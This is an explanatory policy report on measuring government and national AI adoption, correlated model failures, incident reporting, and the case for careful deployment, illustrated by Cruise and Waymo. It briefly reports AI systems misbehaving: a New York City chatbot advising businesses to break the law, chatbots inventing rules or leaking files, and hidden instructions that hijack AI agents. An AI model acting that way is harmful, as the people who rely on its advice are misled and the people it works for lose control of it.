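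Some theorists think the fear of monoculture is exaggerated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that shared advice can reduce overall welfare in one model of a hiring market, and finds no grave risk. But even a small overall loss can fall on the same few applicants every time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can outperform a variety of separate ones if it combines many algorithms. In its comparisons, a shared combination did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm came last. A government that gives every office the same chatbot is using a single shared algorithm. Combinations work best when their algorithms make independent errors, but the errors of leading language models are often correlated.

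### Which remedies reduce the risk?

The remedies work against different failures, so an office may need more than one.

| Remedy | Same wrong answer | Same security weakness | Loss of a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | Helps in part | Helps in part | Helps, if the office has tested it and can switch quickly |
| Another product built on the same model | Little help | Little help | No help if the model itself goes |
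| A local copy of the same open-weight model | No help | Little help; the office has to install repairs itself | Helps |
| Trying updates in a few offices first | Limits new mistakes | Limits new weaknesses | Limits outages caused by updates |
| Staff who can do the work without AI | Helps, if they check the claimant's file | Helps | Helps, if there are enough of them |

Adding a second company's model helps, but the 0.25 per cent figure overstates the benefit because it assumes that the models err independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote several versions of the same program, and a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it describes, combining models gave less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent, and the choice of models mattered far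 more than the wording of their instructions.

An organisation with two suppliers can also depend on a single model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but an office that bought it through two of those clouds would still have lost access after 12 June. Two different models may also both stop if they run in the same data centre and it fails.

Running a model locally reduces dependence on the supplier, which matters most to a government that worries about foreign legal orders. But as with DeepSeek's R1, every local copy keeps the model's faults until the office running it replaces it.

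To catch wrong answers, it is better to add a check that works differently from the AI, such as ordinary software that applies the published benefit rules. That software won't share a language model's tendency to misread complicated questions. A caseworker who reads the file before seeing the AI's answer is also more independent than one who only approves a draft.

The office can measure how much a second model adds by running both on the same 1,000 closed cases. If each gets 50 wrong and their errors are independent, they should share two or three mistakes. If they share about 31, the correlation is 0.6, and the second model is catching far fewer of the first model's errors than the office may have assumed. The office should repeat this test when either supplier changes its model. To test its fallback, it could switch the chatbot off for a day and see whether the remaining staff can handle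 the phone calls.

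## What do national AI adoption figures measure, and what do they miss?

The main national figures on AI adoption are estimates of how many firms or people use AI. None of them would show whether the benefits office had run such tests. Even the estimates of use vary widely, from 18 to 78 per cent in the United States.

The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes, and the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives and weights each answer by the number of people their firm employs. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census Bureau's survey answers in the same way.

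| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 18 per cent | Firms that use AI in any business function (Census) |
| 32 per cent | The same firms, weighted by employment (Census) |
| 41 per cent | Workers who use generative AI for work (Real-Time Population Survey) |
| 54 per cent | Firms that use language models, weighted by employment (Atlanta) |
| 78 per cent | Firms that use any kind of AI, weighted by employment (Atlanta) |

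Adoption figures differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count people. For example, an economy might have ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with ten each. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and 300 of its employees use it, the adoption rate is 10 per cent of firms, 30 per cent of workers, or 91 per cent of workers if everyone at the large firm is counted. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms, with 0.9 per cent of firms employing 56 per cent of workers.

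According to Allen, the figures probably vary mainly because the surveys count different things and sample different groups. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with Atlanta's 78 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the wording, the samples and the people who answer. Allen notes that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas about one in ten Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI.

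### One changed question

Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. In November it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing and accounts. The measured rate rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), and reached about 18 per cent by the end of the year.

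If these figures are plotted as one series, adoption appears to rise by eight points in about two months. Under the old question, it had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or roughly 0.7 points every two months, so about nine-tenths of the apparent jump came from the new wording. The wording distorts the longer trend less, but it still accounts for more than half of the apparent rise from about 6 to 18 per cent between September 2024 and December 2025.

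The new wording also changed how industries compare. By Allen's figures, it raised measured adoption by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. Professional firms had been nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI. With the new wording, they were less than three times as likely, although neither group's actual use had changed much.

Under the new question alone, growth has been modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17 to 20 per cent of firms from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. These data are good by the standards of the field, because the bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, received about 20,000 responses to each survey in late 2025, and does not sell AI products.

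Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys only firms with ten or more employees. It found that 20 per cent used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*. That looks similar to the American figure, but Eurostat asks firms about each of eight listed AI technologies, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

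Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated how American firms would have answered Eurostat's questions in early 2025. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the United States suggests that about 34 per cent of American firms use AI for some purpose, about twice what the Census Bureau found when it broadened its own question. The estimate is rough, because American firms may not divide their AI use in the same way. But it is a good reason not to conclude that Europe is ahead because its reported figure is 20 per cent and the American one is 18.

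The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 78 per cent of respondents said their employer used AI in at least one business function. The figure matches Atlanta's 78 per cent by coincidence, since McKinsey surveys people in many countries. A bank would count as using AI if one marketing team used a chatbot. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from a high figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

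### Counting users from a supplier's data

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from anonymised data from its own products rather than from a survey, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems.

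Microsoft put AI adoption among working-age people at 18.8 per cent worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0 per cent, according to the same article. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 73.3 per cent, according to *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, from the Colombian broadcaster Blu Radio.

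A person needs only one visit to any of 19 AI tools to count as a user, according to the Polish business site Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. Countries with too little data for their own estimate get a regional average instead, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Coverage is also weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

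Microsoft estimated Chinese adoption at 16.4 per cent in early 2026, whereas Chinese state media reported 602 million users, about 43 per cent of the population. Chinese tools that Microsoft does not track could explain much of the difference. Microsoft will count more tools in its next report, which should raise China's figure in particular, according to the Finnish electronics site ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Chinese adoption may then appear to jump, as American adoption did in November 2025 for the same reason, and a politician in Washington could mistake the jump for a rival speeding up its adoption.

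Microsoft also has a commercial interest in adoption. It sells an AI assistant, Copilot, and charges a growing number of customers by how much they use it, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*. The Greek news site news.gr reports that Microsoft plans to invest $15 billion in the top-ranked United Arab Emirates, an important partner. This doesn't show that Microsoft skewed the numbers, and the company publishes its data and method. But it calls the ranking a "National AI Leaderboard", and governments worried about their rank may be more likely to buy its AI products.

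Anthropic measures the use of a single product, its Claude chatbot. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025) reports that the company sampled a million conversations from August 2025. It then calculated, for each country:

usage index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population

Anthropic's index compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of population, so a country at 1 uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and India at 0.27. India was still among the five countries with the most total Claude use in the January 2026 edition, because it has so many people. Since the index compares shares, no country's score would change if everyone in the world used Claude twice as much. The index also can't show whether the United States is ahead of China, its main rival,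 because Anthropic does not offer Claude there.

### Finland and Poland change places

Finland is far ahead of Poland if the measure is firms, and slightly behind if it is people.

| | Firms using AI, 2025 (Eurostat) | Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42 per cent | 31.2 per cent |
| Finland | 37.8 per cent | 29.5 per cent |
| Sweden | 35 per cent | 36.1 per cent |
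| Poland | 8.4 per cent | 31.0 per cent |

Finland's 29.5 per cent is its second-quarter figure minus the growth ETN reports. Poland's 1.5-point lead is too small to mean much in this kind of estimate, but it is striking that the 29-point gap between Finnish and Polish firms disappears.

Both measures could be right. Many Poles may use chatbots at home, for study or at work without their employer's knowledge, while Finnish firms may run AI in systems that few employees use directly. Eurostat also counts older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition, whereas Microsoft counts only generative products. A minister could cite Microsoft's figure to show that Poland had caught up, but Eurostat's firm figure is probably the better guide for Ding's theory, because the gains from a general-purpose technology come when organisations change how they work.

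American workers are more likely than European workers to say they use AI, but surveys of firms have put Europe ahead. The St. Louis Fed's projection shows that much of Europe's lead could be due to differences in the survey questions.

### What a user count leaves out

In adoption figures, a firm that tries a chatbot once in two weeks counts the same as one that runs its whole warehouse with AI. Surveys that measure how much people use AI show that heavy use is less common. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week. In Atlanta's survey, the most common answer was up to one hour a week.

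These figures also don't show how much depends on the AI. A council that uses AI to write its newsletter and a council that uses it to decide benefit claims would each count as one adopter. The St. Louis Fed's data on European firms help a little, since they separate marketing and sales (35 per cent of the firms that use AI) from production (21 per cent). But even within production, a wrong answer can cause anything from a few minutes' delay to the loss of someone's hand.

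National adoption figures don't show how many firms abandoned AI. If four firms in a hundred adopt AI and three others give it up because it kept making mistakes, the adoption rate rises by one percentage point. Those three failures might be the most useful information for a regulator that year.

Results are harder to measure than use. Microsoft reports that software developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, its code-sharing site, 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year before. It counted 2.3 million pull requests (proposed code changes) associated with AI agents in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. These figures measure activity, and more uploads do not necessarily produce more software that people want. The company that doubled its output per developer, for example, could not show how useful the extra code was.

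Adoption is even less closely tied to profit. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 39 per cent reported any effect on its overall operating profit. Some of that gap may exist because profits lag adoption, as they did with factory electrification. Respondents may also not know how AI has affected profit, since few companies can separate its effect from everything else that changed in a year. Allen cites research in which senior executives expected larger productivity gains than their workers did.

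Anthropic (2026) goes further than most by estimating how complex people's tasks are, how much autonomy they give Claude and how often it succeeds. But Claude makes these estimates from the conversations alone. It can judge whether an answer about housing support looks complete, but not whether the person who asked later received the money.

None of the headline adoption figures includes an error rate or the share of organisations that could keep operating if they switched off their AI. A country could therefore rise in every ranking while its AI systems became less reliable.

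### When the measure becomes the target

News outlets already report Microsoft's estimates as a ranking of countries. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports the Emirates' growing lead over Singapore. Blu Radio presents Colombia as the leader of South America, and ETN's headline puts Finland at the tail end of the Nordic countries. This attention can make a government want to raise its figure, even though the figure is a rough estimate.

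Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Suppose a country has 10 million people of working age. If its government persuaded a million of them who had never used AI to open a chatbot once, adoption by Microsoft's definition would rise by ten percentage points without changing how any office works. There is no sign that a government has done this, but ranking countries by this measure gives governments a reason to.

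Broad or vague official targets have the same weakness. The EU wants 75 per cent of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, so a firm that runs its accounting software in the cloud can count towards the goal even if it uses no AI. China has not explained what its 70 per cent target is a share of. Pentagon officials have described the same GenAI.mil users in several different ways.

The greater danger for safety is that a usage target penalises an office for withdrawing a bad system. Suppose two counties each launch ten chatbots, and three in each county give dangerously wrong advice. One county tests its chatbots and switches off the three bad ones, so it reports seven. The other doesn't test and reports ten. If promotions depend on that number, officials will learn not to test their chatbots.

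A target can also distort the statistics without changing how anyone uses AI. If managers expect praise for using AI, more of them will call an old spam filter "AI" in surveys, and adoption will appear to speed up.

### Can incident databases supply the missing number?

Databases of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for failures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs one that uses software to find incidents in news articles. It covers events in which AI caused harm and "hazards", in which it plausibly could have. The separate AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit and editors check.

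These databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong. An office about to buy a chatbot can read about chatbots that invented rules or leaked files, and test for those faults. The databases are much less useful for estimating how often things go wrong, because they include an incident only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and makes it public.

Suppose two countries each run 1,000 AI systems in public services. The first has 10 serious failures, and its press reports nine of them. The second has 30, but officials hide mistakes and journalists find only three. A database built from press reports would show three times as many incidents in the first country, even though it had a third as many failures. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Thome's finding that there were no widespread reports of failures in Chinese government services in early 2025.

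News coverage is uneven within a country too. A self-driving car that hits someone makes the news the same day, but a widow who gives up on a claim after an AI system gives her a wrong answer may never learn that the answer was wrong. Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands of false debts, but each recipient at first saw only their own. A scheme like that can also be recorded as one incident, the same as a chatbot swearing at a customer.

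Even if every AI incident were reported, researchers could not calculate a failure rate from the databases, which do not record how many systems are running or how often people use them. Aviation officials can divide accidents by flights to get an accident rate. Dividing AI incidents by Microsoft's user counts would be misleading, because a million students using AI for homework would lower the rate and make a country's hospital systems look safer.

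In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports, which should make them easier to compare across countries. But a common format doesn't require anyone to file a report, so compulsory reporting for a defined group of systems, such as those that decide benefit claims, would help more. Even then, a sudden rise in reports might be a good sign, because it could mean that offices had started looking for incidents.

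### Pairing use with reliability

A better approach is to publish a few reliability figures next to each usage figure. The office's earlier checks supply most of them.

| Figure on use | Figure to publish beside it |
|---|---|
| Share of letters or decisions that AI helps to produce | Serious mistakes in a random sample |
| Number of AI systems running | Number tested on local cases before launch, and number withdrawn since |
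| Number of staff who review AI output | Share of deliberately planted mistakes that they catch |
| Number of people who depend on the service | Result of the last trial with the AI switched off |

With these pairs, the county that withdrew three bad chatbots would get credit for doing so. The pairs would also show when serious mistakes increase because AI is used more, even though it makes them less often. Suppose AI drafted 400 letters a week last year and 3 per cent contained a serious mistake. Now it drafts 800 a week and 2 per cent do, so the number of letters with a serious mistake has risen from 12 a week to 16.

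One office would struggle to detect that improvement. If it checked 300 letters and found six serious mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent. It would need to check about 3,800 letters each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 2 per cent. A national audit body could check that many by taking 38 letters a year from each of 100 offices. It should choose the letters itself, because an office has as much reason to make its error rate look good as it does its user count.

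Statistics offices could collect some of what adoption figures miss. The US Census Bureau is seeking comments on new questions about AI's economic effects, according to the training company Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The bureau could also ask firms whether they have stopped using an AI system in the past six months, and why. Firms could answer that from memory, whereas few know their AI systems' error rates. If many had stopped because of mistakes, firms about to buy the same kind of system would know what to test first.

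## Does careful deployment cost a country its advantage?

A country that tests its AI systems and withdraws the bad ones will look slow in an adoption ranking. If it also ends up poorer or weaker than a hastier rival, its government will struggle to defend the caution. Whether the careful country falls behind in this way depends on how much the rival gains from its head start and how much of that gain the rival loses to accidents.

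### What a country loses by waiting

Driverless taxis give an unusually clear measure of the benefits lost to delay. Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, estimates that in 270 million miles of driving, its cars had at least 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. That is about three per million miles. In June its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so starting a fleet of that size a year later would have meant about 650 more crashes with injuries. The crash estimate is the company's own, but even if it is double the true number, the delay would have led to hundreds more injuries.

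Delay also doesn't stop people from using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules, because the rules are complicated and governments offer little help with them. While the benefits office spends two years testing its housing chatbot, the widow may ask a commercial one that nobody has tested on local rules, and the office will never see the answer she got.

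Organisations also learn by using AI. Much of what they know is unwritten, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect each industry, and sometimes each organisation, to go through its own trial and error. If they are right, a country that waits cannot simply copy what earlier adopters learned.

Slow adoption is most dangerous where somebody else is attacking. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm with a new model without the slow work of fitting it into an organisation. They worry about schools, hospitals and power grids, and want them to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Armies make a similar argument. A lead of a few months matters little to a civilian economy over forty years, but it could matter a great deal to an army if a war began during those months.

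Governments also fear becoming dependent on whoever moves first. Egan, Michaels and Withers warn in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that if the United States lags in shaping international AI standards, its adversaries may write them. That risk is a better reason to help write the standards than to rush the deployment of a chatbot in a benefits office. A council that rushes to buy a foreign model becomes more dependent on a foreign supplier.

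### Jackson's case for care

Jackson argues in his July 2026 paper for RAND that a country's advantage depends on its net benefit from AI, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that starts later but loses less to accidents could therefore overtake one that started first.

He expects accidents to be routine, an idea he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, separate faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. For example, two faults might together start a fire and silence the alarm. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, people can't pause them, and there is no other way to keep the work going. A university is complex but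 loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom spread.

A chatbot that drafts letters for a caseworker to send the next day is loosely coupled. Suppose the office instead lets an AI agent change claims, and the payment system acts on the changes overnight. If a pension fund alters its data format, the agent might cut hundreds of payments before anyone arrives at work. If the software that sorts complaints reads the same data, it might then mark complaints about the cuts as unfounded.

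Perrow also thought that an extra safety device could create unexpected interactions. If so, a second AI checker might help the office less than a rule that no payment can change for two days.

Perrow's theory does not predict how much AI accidents will cost, so Jackson describes four scenarios that range from a large net benefit to a large net cost. For the two middle scenarios, he sketches what happens if the later country's accident costs are 5 per cent lower. His graphs are notional and have no units. The table uses invented numbers to apply the same 5 per cent reduction to all four scenarios. It assumes that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the later country starts two years after the first.

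| Scenario | First country's yearly accident costs | First country's yearly gain | Later country's yearly gain | When the later country overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit: small, mostly local incidents | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| Small net benefit: larger or more frequent incidents | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 6.4 years |
| Small net cost: damage often spreads between organisations | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
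| Large net cost: near-catastrophic damage | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

In the second row, the later country catches up after *t* years, where 10*t* = 14.5(*t* − 2). In the bottom row, a country would do best never to adopt AI, although Jackson notes that other countries' accidents could still hurt it.

The main weakness of the argument is the range in the last column. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest and mostly confined to whoever caused them. This seems to match the top row, where a country that waited two years to become 5 per cent safer would need a century and a half to catch up. Since nobody knows which row will apply, his case for resilience is better understood as a case for insurance.

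The result in the second row is fragile too, because Jackson assumes for simplicity that neither country's costs change. If the first country learns from its accidents and matches its rival's lower costs after three years, it stays 15.5 ahead permanently. Or if arriving late reduces the second country's yearly benefits from 100 to 95, perhaps because customers have already chosen a supplier, that country gains only 9.5 a year and never catches up.

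National totals also don't show who bears the losses, which Jackson says he leaves out. A country could be in the top row while most of the losses fall on benefit claimants.

However, a careful country does not have to start late, because many of Jackson's measures take little time to set up, such as capping the number of orders an AI agent can place in an hour or giving it access only to the files it needs. If the country started at the same time as its rival with costs 5 per cent lower, it would be ahead from the first year in every row, though only slightly in the top one.

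### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis in San Francisco are the closest thing to a test of this question. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, to run about 300 driverless taxis throughout the city, while Waymo ran about 100, according to Michigan Public (2023). Cruise's chief executive promised several times that scale within six months. Within days of the approval, there were reports of Cruise cars blocking traffic and running stop signs, according to Popular Science's *GM is killing Cruise robotaxis*.

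On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and fled, and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, according to Dallas Innovates' *GM Scraps Its Cruise Robotaxi Service After Resuming Dallas Testing*. This resembles one of Perrow's accidents, because the taxi dragged her by doing what is normally safe after a crash.

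California suspended Cruise's permit that month. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. By then Cruise had lost more than $10 billion and earned less than $500 million, according to Michigan Public (2024). Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

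Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. They describe Waymo as conservative about deployment and Cruise as more aggressive, and add that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies, counting Tesla, are too few to prove this, and other explanations are possible. GM said taxis were not its core business, according to Planetizen's *GM Nixes Robotaxi Division* (2024). Waymo also has a very rich parent, Alphabet, which put $13 billion into Waymo's latest funding round, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal (2026).

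Cruise's conduct after the crash may have contributed as much to the loss of its permit as its haste beforehand. A California regulator alleged that the company covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks. Cruise might have kept its permit despite its haste if it had disclosed them at once, and a slower company that hid the same facts might also have lost its permit.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over their first 127 million miles (Waymo, February 2026). Its record in Atlanta is weaker evidence because the sample is smaller. Its cars there had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles, where Waymo would have expected about 1.2 from human drivers. But if such crashes happen at random, human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

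The comparison between Waymo and Cruise has two limits when applied to countries. Waymo was not a late adopter and had taxis on the same streets as Cruise, so its success supports deploying early with care rather than waiting. Cruise also lost its lead because a regulator could take away its permit, which no one can do to a national government. A government that hurries has to be stopped by its own courts, auditors or voters, and that took more than four years with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

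### When an accident turns the public against a technology

People who favour careful deployment often cite nuclear power. Egan and her colleagues write that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 derailed nuclear power for decades, and they fear that a disaster involving AI could do the same to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a public backlash badly limited nuclear power in many countries.

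Neither work measures the effect, and accidents were not the only cause. American orders for new reactors had already fallen sharply before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Chernobyl also complicates the claim that care gives a country an advantage, because it shows that a careful country can lose a technology through another country's carelessness. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 after the Soviet accident.

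AI may be less exposed to this kind of backlash because its uses are so varied. A wrong diagnosis in one hospital is unlikely to turn people against translation software. Even within one industry, people can tell products apart. Waymo's taxis were still running in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix when GM gave up on Cruise, its own robotaxi business.

A smaller failure can still make users stop trusting the government responsible. New York City's chatbot for businesses told them to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as an example of a public body moving too quickly and testing too little.

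Another argument is that regulation can speed adoption. In 2000 the American ESIGN Act made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people to trust online transactions. In 2016 federal aviation rules set out what drone operators were allowed to do, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. These examples support the argument only weakly. The ESIGN Act removed a legal doubt and did not require any testing. Requiring registration and certification would raise the drone and pilot counts even if no more people flew.

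Badly designed rules can slow adoption without making anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating a whole field, such as benefits, as high-risk, because software that reads scanned forms is far less dangerous than software that decides claims. A good test of whether safety rules raise or lower AI adoption would compare similar organisations under stricter and looser rules. The EU's rules for high-risk AI could have provided such a test from August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

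### Do safety requirements already slow AI in critical uses?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety requirements already hold AI back wherever a mistake would be serious. If they are right, an adoption race would do less damage. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation.

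The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting doctors' own suspicions. This is a good reason to test such tools on a hospital's own patients, but it is poor evidence that safety slows adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found the fault.

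Events in 2025 and 2026 also count against the claim. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. By then, dozens of China's top hospitals had announced they were using DeepSeek's models, often to help with diagnosis. The EU's high-risk rules, which Narayanan and Kapoor gave as an example of law slowing adoption, have still not taken effect. The pair also saw no sign of governments rushing to adopt AI haphazardly, but since then China has set its AI+ targets, and some American agencies have not shown that their high-impact systems meet the required safeguards.

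Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be defended by arguing that an announcement, such as those the hospitals made, is not the same as heavy use. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so the Pentagon's 30-day rule does not contradict it.

Slow adoption can also have causes other than safety, and in those cases the delay does not necessarily make anyone safer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of the legal profession will keep AI from cutting legal costs much any time soon.

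Their claim probably holds best where a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it, as with driverless taxis and many medical devices. It holds less well for general chatbots, because a hospital manager can start using one for diagnoses without anyone's approval.

### Safeguards that cost little time

A government that wants to move quickly can save most of the time a long test would take. The delays in this table are rough estimates for a system like the housing chatbot.

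| Safeguard | Delay to launch | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release with a stopping rule | About seven weeks for the average claimant | Staff to read a sample of conversations |
| Approval scaled to risk | Days for a drafting tool, months for one that decides claims | People who can classify risk honestly |
| Tested fallback | Almost none while experienced staff are still there | Their wages, and a telephone line |
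| Incident reporting | None | Staff time and embarrassment |

The office could release the chatbot in stages, offering it to 5 per cent of claimants for four weeks, 25 per cent for another four, and then everyone. In the earlier two-state example, where a year of benefits was worth $10 billion, this delay would cost about $1.3 billion.

The office should write the stopping rule before launch, when nobody has a success to protect. It might halt the release if staff find two or more serious mistakes in the first 300 conversations they check. A chatbot that makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of conversations would fail this test 98 per cent of the time. One that does so in 0.2 per cent would still fail about one time in eight, delaying the office by a few weeks while it investigated. Such a rule would have helped Cruise when its cars began running stop signs.

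Reading conversations will not reveal every kind of harm, so the office should also call some people who asked about housing support but never applied. A short staged release would miss rare failures, so weapons still need full testing.

**Scaling approval to risk** saves the most time, because most office tools can do little damage. Officials should classify the task rather than the field, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give about scanned forms. They also need someone to audit the classifications.

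A tested fallback hardly delays the launch. It means keeping people who can do the work without AI and holding a trial day without the chatbot. Jackson accepts that fallbacks cost money and are less efficient. They are most useful in his worse scenarios, where a country may have to switch systems off often.

Incident reporting need not delay a launch, because an office can report failures afterwards. Egan and her colleagues want the US government to review serious AI incidents and share the lessons, which would help other offices more than a database built from news stories. The main obstacle is that officials may be punished if they report a failure but not if they stay silent.

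### What rivals could check or share

Limits on model development are hard to enforce, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A promise to test before deployment would probably be even harder to verify. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, whereas deployment happens in thousands of offices. An American inspector could question a Chinese county's public chatbot, but could not tell whether the county had tested it before launch or would follow its own stopping rule.

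Rivals need less verification for civilian systems because a badly tested one mostly harms the country that installed it. This does not hold for weapons, because a state may believe that deploying second would be fatal.

Countries can share the faults they find more easily than they can inspect each other's systems. If one country finds that a model misreads drug doses written in a certain format, it can send the example to another country. The second country can test the example on its own copy of the model within minutes, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. Security faults are harder to share, because a hidden instruction that hijacks a rival's AI agents is also a weapon. Countries could begin by sharing faults that have no military use.

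Egan and her colleagues recommend that the United States discuss with other countries, including adversaries, how to respond to AI incidents in real time. The most urgent reason is that a government may not know whether it is facing an accident or an attack. If a power grid fails and the rival government says its AI agent malfunctioned, that claim would be almost impossible to check in an hour. Jackson points out that most resilience measures work regardless of who or what caused the damage. An operator who can run the grid by hand can restore power first, giving the government time to investigate before deciding whether to retaliate.
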